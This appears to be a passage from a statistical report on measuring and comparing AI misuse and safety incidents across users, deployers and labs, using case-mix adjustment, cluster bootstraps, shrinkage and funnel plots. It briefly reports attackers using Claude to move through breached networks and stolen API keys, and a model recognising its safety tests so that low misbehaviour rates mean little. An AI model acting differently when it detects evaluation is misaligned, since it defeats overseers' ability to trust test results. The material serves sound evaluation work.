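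Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed 3,099 addresses from a later, larger version of WildChat because they probably belonged to shared networks. Each appeared with too many countries, states or languages, or had more than 161 conversations. These addresses were 0.17% of the total but had 21% of the conversations, so treating each address as one person would have made use look extremely concentrated. Removing them is only a partial solution, because the limit of 161 conversations would also exclude a real person who used the chatbot every day, and a study of concentration needs to include such users.

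Even if every user could be identified perfectly, the public logs wouldn't represent ordinary users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whom Microsoft identifies by logins and cookies. WildChat had far more expert users and many automated prompts. Another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from sites where people test and compare models. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), such users try more hostile and explicit prompts, especially early on.

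Researchers could answer the question much better with Microsoft's records than with the public logs, but Hicke and Tomlinson used them to study general habits, not misuse. They found that individual users barely changed their behaviour over six months. If misuse is just as habitual, an account's past violations should help predict its future ones, much as they do for doctors.

Accounts run by AI agents give the clearest evidence of the difference between posting a lot and being especially likely to post harmful content. *Form Without Function* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post. Ten accounts produced 141,258 (20.5%) of the 688,418 items that the researchers classified as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The account with the most such items, 22,447, ranked first partly because it posted so much, since only 35% of its posts were toxic. For two others in the top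 ten, the toxic shares were 94% and 99%, so they would stand out even after adjusting for how much they posted, unless nearly everything on the site was toxic. Six more had shares between 63% and 65%, so close that one person may have been running several of them.

### How incidents are spread across companies

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents and could match 1,901 of them to US company filings. The matched incidents appear concentrated in a few companies. They involve 145 companies, but Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, about 3% of the companies, account for 76% of the incidents. If all 145 had been equally likely to have an incident, the five with the most would have had about 6% of the incidents by chance.

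The 76% depends heavily on which incidents the researchers could match. The five companies' matched incidents are about 16% of all 9,001. Most of the rest involve no company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This excludes OpenAI, which has more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet, and TikTok, Anthropic and X, which come next among the private companies. Malicious actors and misuse make up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, mainly because so many reports of scams and deepfakes name no company. The 76% is therefore very weak evidence about whose products people misuse.

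The ranking partly reflects company size, since the top five are among the largest companies in the world. But Allmendinger and colleagues count 72 incidents for Apple, fewer than for Tesla, a much smaller company. Tesla sells cars with driver-assistance software, and a car that makes a mistake can kill somebody, which attracts investigators and reporters. Alphabet's incidents include misleading AI-generated images in Google Search, and each such incident counts as one, the same as a fatal Tesla crash.

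Press attention also contributes, but nobody has measured how much. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases built from news stories overrepresent incidents at large, English-speaking companies. The effects of use and attention multiply, so a company with 20 times as many users as an equally safe competitor, and four times the chance that journalists report a failure, would have 80 times as many incidents in a database.

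The number of users and the amount of press coverage are hard to separate as factors because they often rise together. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, shows a sharp rise in incidents linked to OpenAI in 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The launch brought OpenAI both millions of users and worldwide press coverage.

In the tracker, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10% of the incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers. If all ten were named companies, the other eight would average 9.5% each, almost as much as Meta, so it seems more likely that "unknown" is one of the ten. The developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents, so even the top of the ranking could change if investigators identified more developers.

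### Anthropic's reports on banned accounts

Unlike outside researchers, AI companies can see what individual accounts do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. Anthropic banned well over a million accounts in that period, for all kinds of reasons, so the 832 are a small and unrepresentative sample.

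Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the attacker posed, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The average score was 46.8. The highest-risk pattern was using Claude to move through a network after breaking in, and the 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4. They made up 6.5% of the accounts and 7.8% of the total score, which looks like almost no concentration.

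But the score can't show how concentrated the harm was, because it is capped at 100. One account in the study belonged to a spying campaign that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It scored 100, about twice the average, although it may have done far more than twice as much harm as the average account. A measure with no upper limit, such as the number of victims or the money lost, would be much more useful.

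The study shows that the number of attack techniques an account uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The spying campaign used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A company that watched only the accounts using the most techniques could therefore miss the most dangerous one. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

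The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If investigators also gathered more detail on serious cases in the second half, those accounts would have been more likely to enter the study.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives a better idea of how many victims one attacker can reach. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers targeted about 50 organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked around 30 AI companies in four days. Other criminals broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

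If most people who misuse Claude harm nobody, a few attackers like these could account for most of the victims. We can't confirm this from the report because its cases aren't typical. Calculating the share of victims harmed by the worst offenders would also require victim counts for ordinary offenders, including those who harmed nobody.

The report also describes how attackers steal *API keys*, the codes that let a company's software use a model, and run their operations at that company's expense. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and switched between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. Such theft would distort any ranking of accounts, because one attacker's activity would appear as misuse by several innocent customers.

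### Where use and chance fall short as explanations

| Who was counted | Period | More than chance? | More than use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and five other sites | 24 hours in January 2026 | Yes | Unknown |
| People who requested deepfakes on Civitai | October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | Slightly, if at all |
| Addresses that used seven jailbreaks in WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | Yes | Unknown |
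| Top ten accounts on Moltbook | Early 2026 | Yes | Yes, for at least two |
| 145 companies with SEC filings | January 2016 to September 2026 | Yes | Unknown |
| 832 banned Claude accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Only the Moltbook data clearly show more concentration than chance and amount of use can explain, and they cover toxic posts by AI agents, not people misusing a chatbot. Grok probably also produced more sexualised images than chance and amount of use can explain, given what ChatGPT refused to do, but confirming this would require the number of such images per thousand image requests at several companies.

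The largest gap is in data on deployers. Nobody has published incident counts and usage figures for each of the many products that run on one model, so there is no AI equivalent of the finding that 3% of Australian doctors accounted for 49% of complaints. An AI lab could compile these figures from its own records, at least for the misuse it detects, and publish them without customers' names.

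## Comparing the safety of different labs

Dividing each lab's incidents by its total use wouldn't show whose models are safer, even if every lab published both figures. One lab may serve riskier uses than another, or most of its incidents may come from a single customer. An analyst has to account for both, then check how much of the remaining gap could come from small numbers of incidents or from one very severe event.

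### Adjusting for riskier uses

A lab's *case mix* is the blend of riskier and safer uses it serves. People in distress confide in companion apps, while coding tools mostly get requests to fix bugs. A lab that serves many companion apps will therefore tend to have more incidents, even if its models behave well.

Hospitals with older or sicker patients have the same problem. Their statisticians compare the observed number of deaths with the number they would expect if similar patients had died at the average rate. For a lab, the analyst multiplies its use in each category by the average incident rate for that category across all labs, then adds up the results. Suppose Lab C supplies many companion apps and Lab D few:

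| | Average incidents per million conversations | Lab C's conversations | Expected | Lab D's conversations | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 10 | 40 million | 400 | 5 million | 50 |
| General assistants | 2 | 40 million | 80 | 45 million | 90 |
| Coding tools | 0.5 | 20 million | 10 | 50 million | 25 |
| Total | | 100 million | 490 | 100 million | 165 |

If C has 440 incidents and D has 198, C's rate per conversation is 2.2 times D's. But C's *observed-to-expected ratio* is 440 ÷ 490 = 0.90, and D's is 198 ÷ 165 = 1.20. C has 10% fewer incidents than an average lab would have with the same uses, and D has 20% more.

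These ratios compare each lab with the average, so they can mislead when used to compare labs with each other. For example, two labs might both have 8 incidents per million conversations in companion apps (better than average) and 1 per million in coding tools (worse than average). If companion apps make up 90% of the first lab's use and 10% of the second's, and coding tools make up the rest, the first lab's ratio is 0.81 and the second's is 1.17, although they are equally safe in both categories. Applying each lab's rates to the same mix of uses avoids this problem, but it requires enough incidents in every category to estimate a rate.

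A single score also hides differences that matter to customers. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, describe two institutions where neither is better overall, because one gets better results with people who start with low scores and the other with people who start with high scores. Likewise, a pharmacy chain choosing a model should look at the lab's incident rate for health chatbots rather than its overall rate.

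The categories should describe what users want from a product, not how carefully the lab behaved. If an analyst created a category for companion apps without age checks, its high average incident rate would raise the expected incident count of any lab that supplied such apps, so the lab would look no worse for having supplied them.

Real chatbots differ in case mix. In the publicly shared conversations that *ShareChat* collected, 63% of requests to Perplexity were for information, compared with 34% of requests to ChatGPT. On all five services in the dataset, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies and 1.8% of Perplexity's, a ratio of 3.5. But it also flagged 4.0% of Grok users' messages and 1.3% of Perplexity users' messages. Dividing the reply rate by the user rate gives 1.6 for Grok and 1.4 for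 Perplexity, which removes most of the gap.

This adjustment may go too far, because a rude chatbot can provoke rude messages, and the calculation would then discount part of the chatbot's own behaviour. The results also depend on the detector. A second program, Detoxify, flagged Claude's replies most often, at 6.4%, while OpenAI's software flagged 3.1% of them. The dataset contains just 946 Claude conversations, so neither figure is precise.

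### When one deployment drives the gap

Suppose Labs A and B have the same case mix, the same amount of use and 1,000 deployments each. A has 120 incidents, 90 from one deployment and one each from 30 others. B has 60 incidents, each from a different deployment. A's incident rate is twice B's, but it falls to about half of B's if the deployment with 90 incidents is excluded.

The usual margin of error is valid only when incidents are independent. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of a count is its square root, so A's count of 120 has a 95% interval of about 99 to 141. The ratio between the labs has an interval of about 1.5 to 2.7, which would be strong evidence that A is worse if all 120 incidents were independent. But 90 of them occurred in one product and probably share a cause, which makes those 90 closer to a single piece of evidence.

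A better method is to resample whole deployments, which statisticians call a *cluster bootstrap*. A computer draws 1,000 deployments at random from A's list, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others never. It adds up their incidents, does the same for B, and repeats both steps thousands of times. Each draw has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing the large deployment, so the chance that all 1,000 draws miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

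| Times the large deployment appears | Share of resamples | A's typical total | Ratio to B's typical 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 30 | 0.5 |
| Once | 37% | 120 | 2 |
| Twice | 18% | 210 | 3.5 |
| Three times or more | 8% | 300 or more | 5 or more |

The middle 95% of A's totals range from about 22 to 307, and the ratio between the labs ranges from about 0.4 to nearly 6, so we can't tell from these data which lab is safer.

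Even this range makes B look too safe, because B's list contains no disastrous deployment and so no resample of it can contain one. If every deployment at both labs had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong each year, a lab with 1,000 deployments would have a 37% chance of a year without a disaster. So the two labs could be equally careful, and B could have avoided a disaster by luck.

Kumar and colleagues applied this method to their registry of agent failures, where 24% of the 336 records involved real harm. Treating the records as independent gives an interval of 20% to 29% for that share. Resampling all the records from the same website together widens the interval to 15% to 38%, about the precision that 50 independent records would give.

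### Whether to leave the large deployment out

Lab A could argue that the deployment is weak evidence about how safe its model is. The customer may have written reckless instructions or removed a filter, and the other 999 products had half as many incidents as Lab B's. A company planning a well-run product would reasonably want to know that.

But A chose to supply that customer and profited from it. If B had turned the same customer away, leaving the deployment out would hide a difference in how carefully the labs choose their customers. Leaving it out would also let a lab delete its worst case after seeing the results. Any exclusion rule should at least apply to both labs, which would leave A with 30 incidents and B with 59.

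The timing of the incidents affects how much blame A deserves. If all 90 happened in one weekend, A may have had no chance to step in. If they happened over ten months while complaints arrived, A could have cut the customer off.

When one deployment causes most of the harm attributed to a lab's model, analysts should publish the incident count both with and without it, and should set the rule for exclusions before looking at the data. The full count is the right one for judging the lab's conduct, because the harm happened and the lab had some power to prevent it. Leaving the deployment out probably makes the count more useful for predicting how the model will behave in somebody else's product.

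Sometimes the outlier reflects a product decision rather than an incident. Trout and colleagues found that a single bulk action made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. OpenAI had dropped a feature called "discoverable links" and automatically removed the existing links. Trout and colleagues were right to exclude this action, because it didn't reflect a wave of misuse.

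### Small numbers and clean records

Suppose deployers average 2 incidents per million uses. A small deployer has 3 incidents in 0.5 million uses, and a large one has 300 in 50 million. Both have a raw rate of 6 per million. A small deployer with an average rate would have 3 or more incidents about 8% of the time, so among 1,000 such deployers, about 80 would look this bad by chance. A large deployer with an average rate would have about 100 incidents and would almost never have 300.

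*Shrinkage* allows for this by pulling each estimate toward the group average, most strongly when there is little data. In the gamma-Poisson model, a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a mean of 2 per million works like an extra record of 2 incidents in 1 million uses, which the analyst adds to each deployer's own record:

estimated rate per million = (incidents + 2) ÷ (millions of uses + 1)

The small deployer's estimate falls from 6 to 5 ÷ 1.5 = 3.3, while the large deployer's barely changes, at 302 ÷ 51 = 5.9. The small deployer is still probably worse than average, because under this model there is an 82% chance that its true rate exceeds the average of 2.

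The small deployer's estimate depends on how much deployers' true rates differ. If they varied as much as those of the Australian doctors, with a shape of about 0.12, the estimate would fall only to 5.6. It also depends on the comparison group. If the small deployer runs a companion app, and companion apps average 10 incidents per million, the estimate rises to 7.1 with the shape kept at 2.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a small deployer that is dangerous. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's version assumes that institutions are broadly similar once the analyst has adjusted for their circumstances. That assumption is weakest where a few deployers cause most of the harm, so a regulator shouldn't dismiss a serious complaint just because the deployer's shrunken rate looks ordinary.

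A deployer with no incidents also has an uncertain rate. If the true rate is *r* per use, the chance of no incidents in *n* uses is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* uses without an incident. For 0.5 million uses, the limit is 6 per million, three times the average. The deployer would need 1.5 million uses without an incident to show that its rate is below the average of 2 per million.

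The same limit applies to labs' own tests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined about 100,000 replies from each of five OpenAI models. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. A behaviour that common would occur 30,000 times in a billion conversations. This calculation assumes that the grading software catches every case. If it misses half of them, the rate needed for a 95% chance of detection doubles to 0.006%.

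### Funnel plots instead of league tables

Newspapers rank hospitals and would probably rank labs too. Chance variation in a hospital's death rate shrinks with the square root of its number of patients, so a hospital with four times as many patients has half the variation. Small hospitals are therefore overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, examined a ranking of 152 English hospital trusts by death rate. Trusts with fewer than 65,000 admissions made up 45% of all the trusts but 65% (13 of 20) of those listed as best or worst. None of the 27 largest trusts were among those 20.

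Ranks are unreliable even when institutions really differ. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, simulated the true success rates of 52 British clinics 10,000 times and ranked the clinics each time. The published rates of 18 clinics differed clearly from the national average, but they could place only one clinic in the bottom quarter with any confidence. A clinic that ranked sixth from the top, based on 82 treatments, might not have belonged in the top half. Another fell 22 places in a year, although chance could explain the change in its success rate.

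A *funnel plot* shows the same data without ranking anyone. Each lab is a dot, with its expected number of incidents along the bottom and its observed-to-expected ratio up the side. Two curves mark the range in which chance would put 95% of labs with average safety, roughly 1 ± 1.96 ÷ √expected:

| Expected incidents | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02–1.98 |
| 100 | 0.80–1.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–1.02 |

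According to *Benchmarking survival outcomes*, funnel plots have become the standard way to evaluate quality of care. Lab C's ratio of 0.90 is just outside its funnel plot range of 0.91 to 1.09, and Lab D's ratio of 1.20 is outside its range of 0.85 to 1.15. But these ranges assume that incidents are independent. If incidents cluster in a few deployments, so that the variance is four times what the Poisson distribution implies, the ranges double in width and both labs fall inside them.

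Very large labs have the opposite problem, because their range is too narrow. With 10,000 expected incidents, a ratio of 1.03 falls outside it, but nobody can estimate the risk of companion apps to within 3%. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study submitted to Britain's assessment of university research, describes how statisticians who monitor hospitals allow for imperfect risk adjustment by stopping the funnel from narrowing indefinitely as volume grows.

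A small outlier may also have a real safety problem rather than bad luck. Mid Staffordshire, one of the small trusts among the ten worst in Tu and Gilthorpe's table, later became the subject of a public inquiry. Significance's *Stafford Hospital* notes that two methods of calculating the funnel's limits flag significantly different numbers of hospitals. The funnel can help identify which hospitals or labs to investigate, but it can't prove that those inside it are safe.

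Rankings can also change behaviour for the worse. Marshall and Spiegelhalter report a concern in heart surgery that simplistic performance figures may lead doctors to avoid high-risk patients. A lab could similarly lower its incident count and improve its ranking by blocking everyone who mentions suicide, but some of those people might then turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Case-mix adjustment weakens this incentive, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warn that adjusted tables have many of the same faults as unadjusted ones.

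### Severe incidents

So far, a wrong refund and a death have each counted as one incident. Adding up the harm seems an obvious improvement, but the total may depend on a handful of events. Suppose harm follows a *Pareto distribution*, in which the share of incidents that cause more than *x* times the minimum harm is x^(−α). If the exponent α is 1.2, about 6% of incidents cause more than 10 times the minimum and 0.4% cause more than 100 times. The worst fraction *p* of incidents accounts for this share of all harm:

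share = p^(1 − 1/α)

For the worst 1%, that is 0.01^(1/6), or 46%. The worst 10% account for 68%.

The average is then very unstable. If the minimum loss is $10,000, the true average is $60,000, while the median is only about $18,000. In a year with 100 incidents, there is a 10% chance that the largest costs at least $3 million, which alone would add at least $30,000 to that year's average. In most years no such event happens, and the average looks deceptively low. More data helps only slowly. With an exponent of 1.2, halving the typical error takes about 64 times as many incidents, instead of the usual four.

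The 1.2 is assumed, not measured from AI data. But Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing invented refund policies in 2022 and wrongful-death cases in 2025. They also report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could harm many deployers' customers at once. An average of past losses would be little help in predicting such an event.

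Counts by severity band are much more stable. Here are two labs with the same amount of use and the same case mix:

| Severity | Lab E | Lab F |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 500 | 200 |
| Minor injury, or loss under $10,000 | 80 | 90 |
| Serious injury, or loss of $10,000 to $1 million | 12 | 30 |
| Death, or loss over $1 million | 1 | 0 |

Lab E has nearly twice as many incidents in total as Lab F, but most are near misses, which E may record more carefully. F's 30 serious incidents, compared with E's 12, are more worrying. Counts in the top severity band don't show which lab is safer, because by the rule of three, F's count of zero is compatible with an underlying average of up to 3 such events a year.

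### What labs publish now

Few of the safety figures that labs publish support a comparison between labs.

| Published figure | Valid comparison | Invalid comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement totals and threat reports | How a lab's enforcement activity changes, if its rules and detection stay the same | Amount of misuse at two labs |
| Scores in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models | Models tested together in one card | Scores from different cards or labs |
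| Rates from replayed conversations | Successive models from one lab | Labs that replayed different conversations |
| Rates from common prompts | Models from different labs | Finished products with their own safeguards |
| Estimates of how many users are in crisis | One service over time, with the same detector | Safety of two services |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million account bans for half a year. Totals like this can't show which lab has more misuse, because they depend on how much misuse each lab detects and don't reflect how severe it was.

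Threat reports describe individual cases in detail, but counting those cases would be no better, because two labs could report the same attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. European rules at least require a common format for transparency reports, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) comes with the standard templates.

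OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its own, because the tests and grading change. OpenAI also tests on cases that its existing models handled badly, which can make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. For example, an old and a new model might each fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 in ordinary use, but on different prompts. On a test made of 500 prompts that the old model failed, the old model would fail all 500 and the new one might fail none, although they are equally safe in ordinary use. A competitor's model would get the same unearned advantage over the old model.

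Test settings also differ. The system card reports results for the model without the additional safeguards that protect the finished product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that setting represents most use. If another lab tested at its highest setting, the comparison would reflect differences in reasoning effort as well as in safety.

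A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes the evaluator Apollo Research as saying that GPT-6 Astra recognised its tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

OpenAI researchers have developed a more realistic test, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took random ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way to check the test's predictions.

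For banned content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests made of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool as a calculator. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

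The method did less well against the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will behave like the last one. It beat that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It did better when rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The data also left out Enterprise customers and all use through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, so the results don't cover deployments like the pharmacy chatbot.

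OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Comparing two models on the same tasks is valid, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of flags. With 4 flags against 8, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.7, while with 400 against 800 it would be between 0.44 and 0.56, if the flags were independent.

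Giving every model the same conversations is the closest thing to a fair comparison between labs, because it removes differences in what their users ask. Sheahan and Carroll gave 15 models from four labs 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Anthropic's testing tool Petri had also scored 11 of the models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

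An OpenAI model used as a judge may favour other OpenAI models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They repeated the comparison with a different judge, o3, and the order hardly changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check couldn't reveal a preference that the two judges share. Using a judge from each of the four labs would be a better test.

The prompts date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. In a separate test on OpenAI's models, Sheahan and Carroll compared misbehaviour on WildChat prompts with real rates in ChatGPT. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average, and the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents. The ranking is therefore decent evidence about ordinary chat but weak evidence about agents.

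OpenAI's 0.15% estimate of users in crisis describes the people who use ChatGPT, not how well it responds to them. If a competitor published 0.3%, the competitor might have more vulnerable users, a broader definition of crisis or a more sensitive detector. To compare the figures, both companies would have to run their detectors on the same set of conversations. To compare safety, they would also need the share of those conversations in which the chatbot responded badly, judged by the same standard.

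### What each lab would have to disclose

Outsiders could make most of these adjustments themselves if each lab published the following, using shared definitions:

- **Use by category:** the number of conversations and agent tasks per quarter for each type of product, including use through the API.
- **Incidents by deployment:** each deployment's incidents and amount of use under a code instead of the customer's name, including deployments with no incidents.
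- **Severity:** the number of incidents in each band, with near misses and test runs listed separately.
- **Detection:** the share of planted violations that the lab's monitors caught, and the date of every change to its rules or monitoring.
- **Test conditions:** how the lab chose the prompts, which model graded the replies, which settings and safeguards were on, and the raw number of failures and attempts.
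- **Results on common prompts:** every reply to a shared set of recent conversations and agent tasks, so that outsiders can grade all labs' models in the same way.

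## Directing oversight at the few: when it works and when it does not

If labs published incident figures for each deployment, a regulator might find that 5% of deployers caused a third of last year's incidents. How much harm the regulator could prevent by watching those deployers depends on whether they would otherwise cause a large share of next year's incidents, and on whether oversight stops the harm or only moves it elsewhere.

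### Regression to the mean

Suppose 1,000 deployers of equal size average one incident each a year. Their underlying rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 0.5, so most are below the average and a few are far above it. For a deployer that had *x* incidents this year, shrinkage gives:

expected incidents next year = (x + 0.5) ÷ 1.5

A deployer with 10 incidents this year can expect 7 next year, even if it changes nothing. It probably has a high rate, but it probably also had bad luck, which won't carry over. A deployer with no incidents this year can expect 0.33 incidents next year. Statisticians call this movement toward the average *regression to the mean*.

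The size of the drop depends on how much deployers' underlying incident rates differ. With a shape of 0.12, roughly that of the Australian doctors, a deployer with 10 incidents in one year could expect 9 the next. With a shape of 2, it could expect 4. If all deployers had the same underlying rate, it could expect 1.

The top deployers' share of incidents also falls the next year. In the example with shape 0.5, about 49 of the 1,000 deployers would have five or more incidents in a year and account for 330 of the 1,000 incidents. The next year, the same 49 would have about 236. If close oversight halved that number, it would prevent 118 incidents, or 12% of the total. A regulator who relied on the first year's figures would have expected to prevent 165.

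Regression to the mean also makes useless oversight look effective. If the regulator sends all 49 deployers a warning letter and they all ignore it, their incidents will still fall by 28%. If the letter instead prevents a fifth of their incidents, the fall will be 43%, about twice the true effect. To measure the letter's effect, the regulator could send it to a random half of the 49 and compare incidents in the two halves.

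All of this assumes that underlying rates stay the same, which they may not if a lab replaces the model behind a product.

### Finding rare misuse among innocent accounts

For individual users, the difficulty is usually that serious misuse is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them are involved in serious misuse. The company's software flags 90% of those accounts and, by mistake, 1% of the others:

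| | Misuse | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The software's *sensitivity*, the share of misusers it flags, is 90%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged accounts that are involved in misuse, is 900 ÷ 100,890, or 0.9%. If the company banned every flagged account, it would lock out 111 innocent customers for each misuser.

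Catching all 1,000 misusers would raise the positive predictive value only to 1.0%. Reducing mistaken flags from 1% to 0.01% of innocent accounts would raise it to 47%. When misuse is this rare, a company gains far more from reducing mistaken flags than from catching the last few misusers.

It can also have people review the flagged accounts. If reviewers correctly confirm 90% of the misusers and clear 99% of the innocent customers, 810 misusers and 1,000 innocent customers remain flagged, which gives a positive predictive value of 45%. At ten minutes per account, the review would take about 16,800 hours. The real result would probably be worse, because a conversation that the software misclassifies, such as a novelist's questions about poisons, may mislead a reviewer too.

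How accurate the flags need to be depends on what the company does with flagged accounts. Suppose stopping one misuser does nine times as much good as closing one innocent account does harm. Closing flagged accounts is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of them are involved in misuse. A milder step, such as limiting an account until someone reviews it, could be reasonable at a lower percentage.

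Deployers are easier to screen because there are fewer of them and each has a longer record. A regulator could examine 49 companies by hand before deciding anything.

### Replacing the worst police officers

In *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, Chalfin and Kaplan (2020) estimated how much a police department would gain by removing the officers with the most complaints. Over five years, 2% of Chicago's officers accounted for 26% of complaints about the use of force. If complaints had been distributed by chance alone, the top 2% would still have accounted for about 18% of them.

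They then simulated a policy using officers whom Chicago hired from 2000 to 2007 and still employed in 2017. They ranked the officers by complaints in their first 18 months, replaced those with the most complaints with officers from the middle fifth of the ranking, and calculated the change in complaints over the next ten years. They repeated the simulation with five years of complaints and a follow-up of six and a half years.

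| Officers replaced | Fall in force complaints, 18-month record | Fall in force complaints, five-year record |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Top 5% | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 10% | 6.0% | 16.5% |

The gains are small because early complaints predicted later ones only weakly. Of the 2% of officers with the most force complaints in their first 18 months, 26% were in the top 10% over the following decade, compared with the 10% expected by chance, but about three quarters were not. Officers at the 90th percentile of the early ranking went on to have 2.76 force complaints each, compared with 1.67 for the median officer, so each replacement prevented about one complaint in ten years.

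A five-year record predicts better, but the department would have to wait while complaints accumulated. Replacing a tenth of the force would also be drastic in a city that dismissed less than 0.2% of its officers a year. But the simulation may understate the benefits because it leaves out deterrence. Officers may behave better if they know that the department acts on complaints.

The other Chicago study, by Rozema and Schanzenbach, looks more favourable to targeting the worst officers, but the saving is small relative to the city's total payments. According to the American Economic Association, replacing the worst 1% (120 officers) with average ones would have saved the city over $6 million in lawsuit payouts from 2009 to 2014, or about $50,000 per officer, which could easily justify the effort. The Institute for Policy Research's *Good Cop, Bad Cop* puts the city's total payments for police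 misconduct at nearly $50 million a year, so the saving would have been about 2% of the total.

### Doctors with many claims, and feedback from colleagues

Among 480,894 US physicians who practised between 2008 and 2015, the 2.3% with two or more paid malpractice claims accounted for 39% of all paid claims. Of the physicians with five or more paid claims, 93% kept practising, although their odds of leaving medicine were 45% higher than those of similar physicians with none.

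Doctors with paid claims who kept practising were no more likely than others to move to another state. This may be because hospitals must look up a doctor's paid claims in a national data bank before letting the doctor practise there. However, doctors with five or more claims had 2.4 times the odds of moving into solo practice, where fewer colleagues can notice a mistake. These associations don't prove that the claims caused the moves, but they suggest that pressure on a few actors can push them toward places with less oversight.

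A gentler approach is to tell doctors that their complaint scores are unusually high. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a programme in which a trained colleague visits these doctors, usually for about half an hour once a year. From 2005 to 2009, colleagues at 16 US medical centres visited 373 of them. Scores improved by at least 15% for 64% of the doctors, stayed about the same for 19% and got worse for 17%. There was no comparison group, and many would have improved anyway because the programme selects doctors when their scores are high.

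In *An Effective Program to Reduce Malpractice Claims and Payments*, Doub, Hickson and colleagues studied a large orthopaedic practice that adopted the programme in 2009. The programme flagged 42 clinicians, and 38 of them had better scores after feedback. Malpractice costs per flagged clinician fell by 83%, from $95,592 before the first visit to $16,368 afterwards.

Those costs are totals for all the years before and after each visit. A surgeon whose first visit came in 2018 could have had many years of costs beforehand and only two or three afterwards. The average annual cost for the whole practice also fell by 87%, so something other than the visits may have reduced costs for everyone. The practice had set up a complaints office and trained new staff in its standards. The state had also limited malpractice damages, although the analysis of the whole practice adjusted for state trends.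 Doub and colleagues accept that the programme didn't necessarily cause the fall. Six of them work for Vanderbilt, which charges for the programme.

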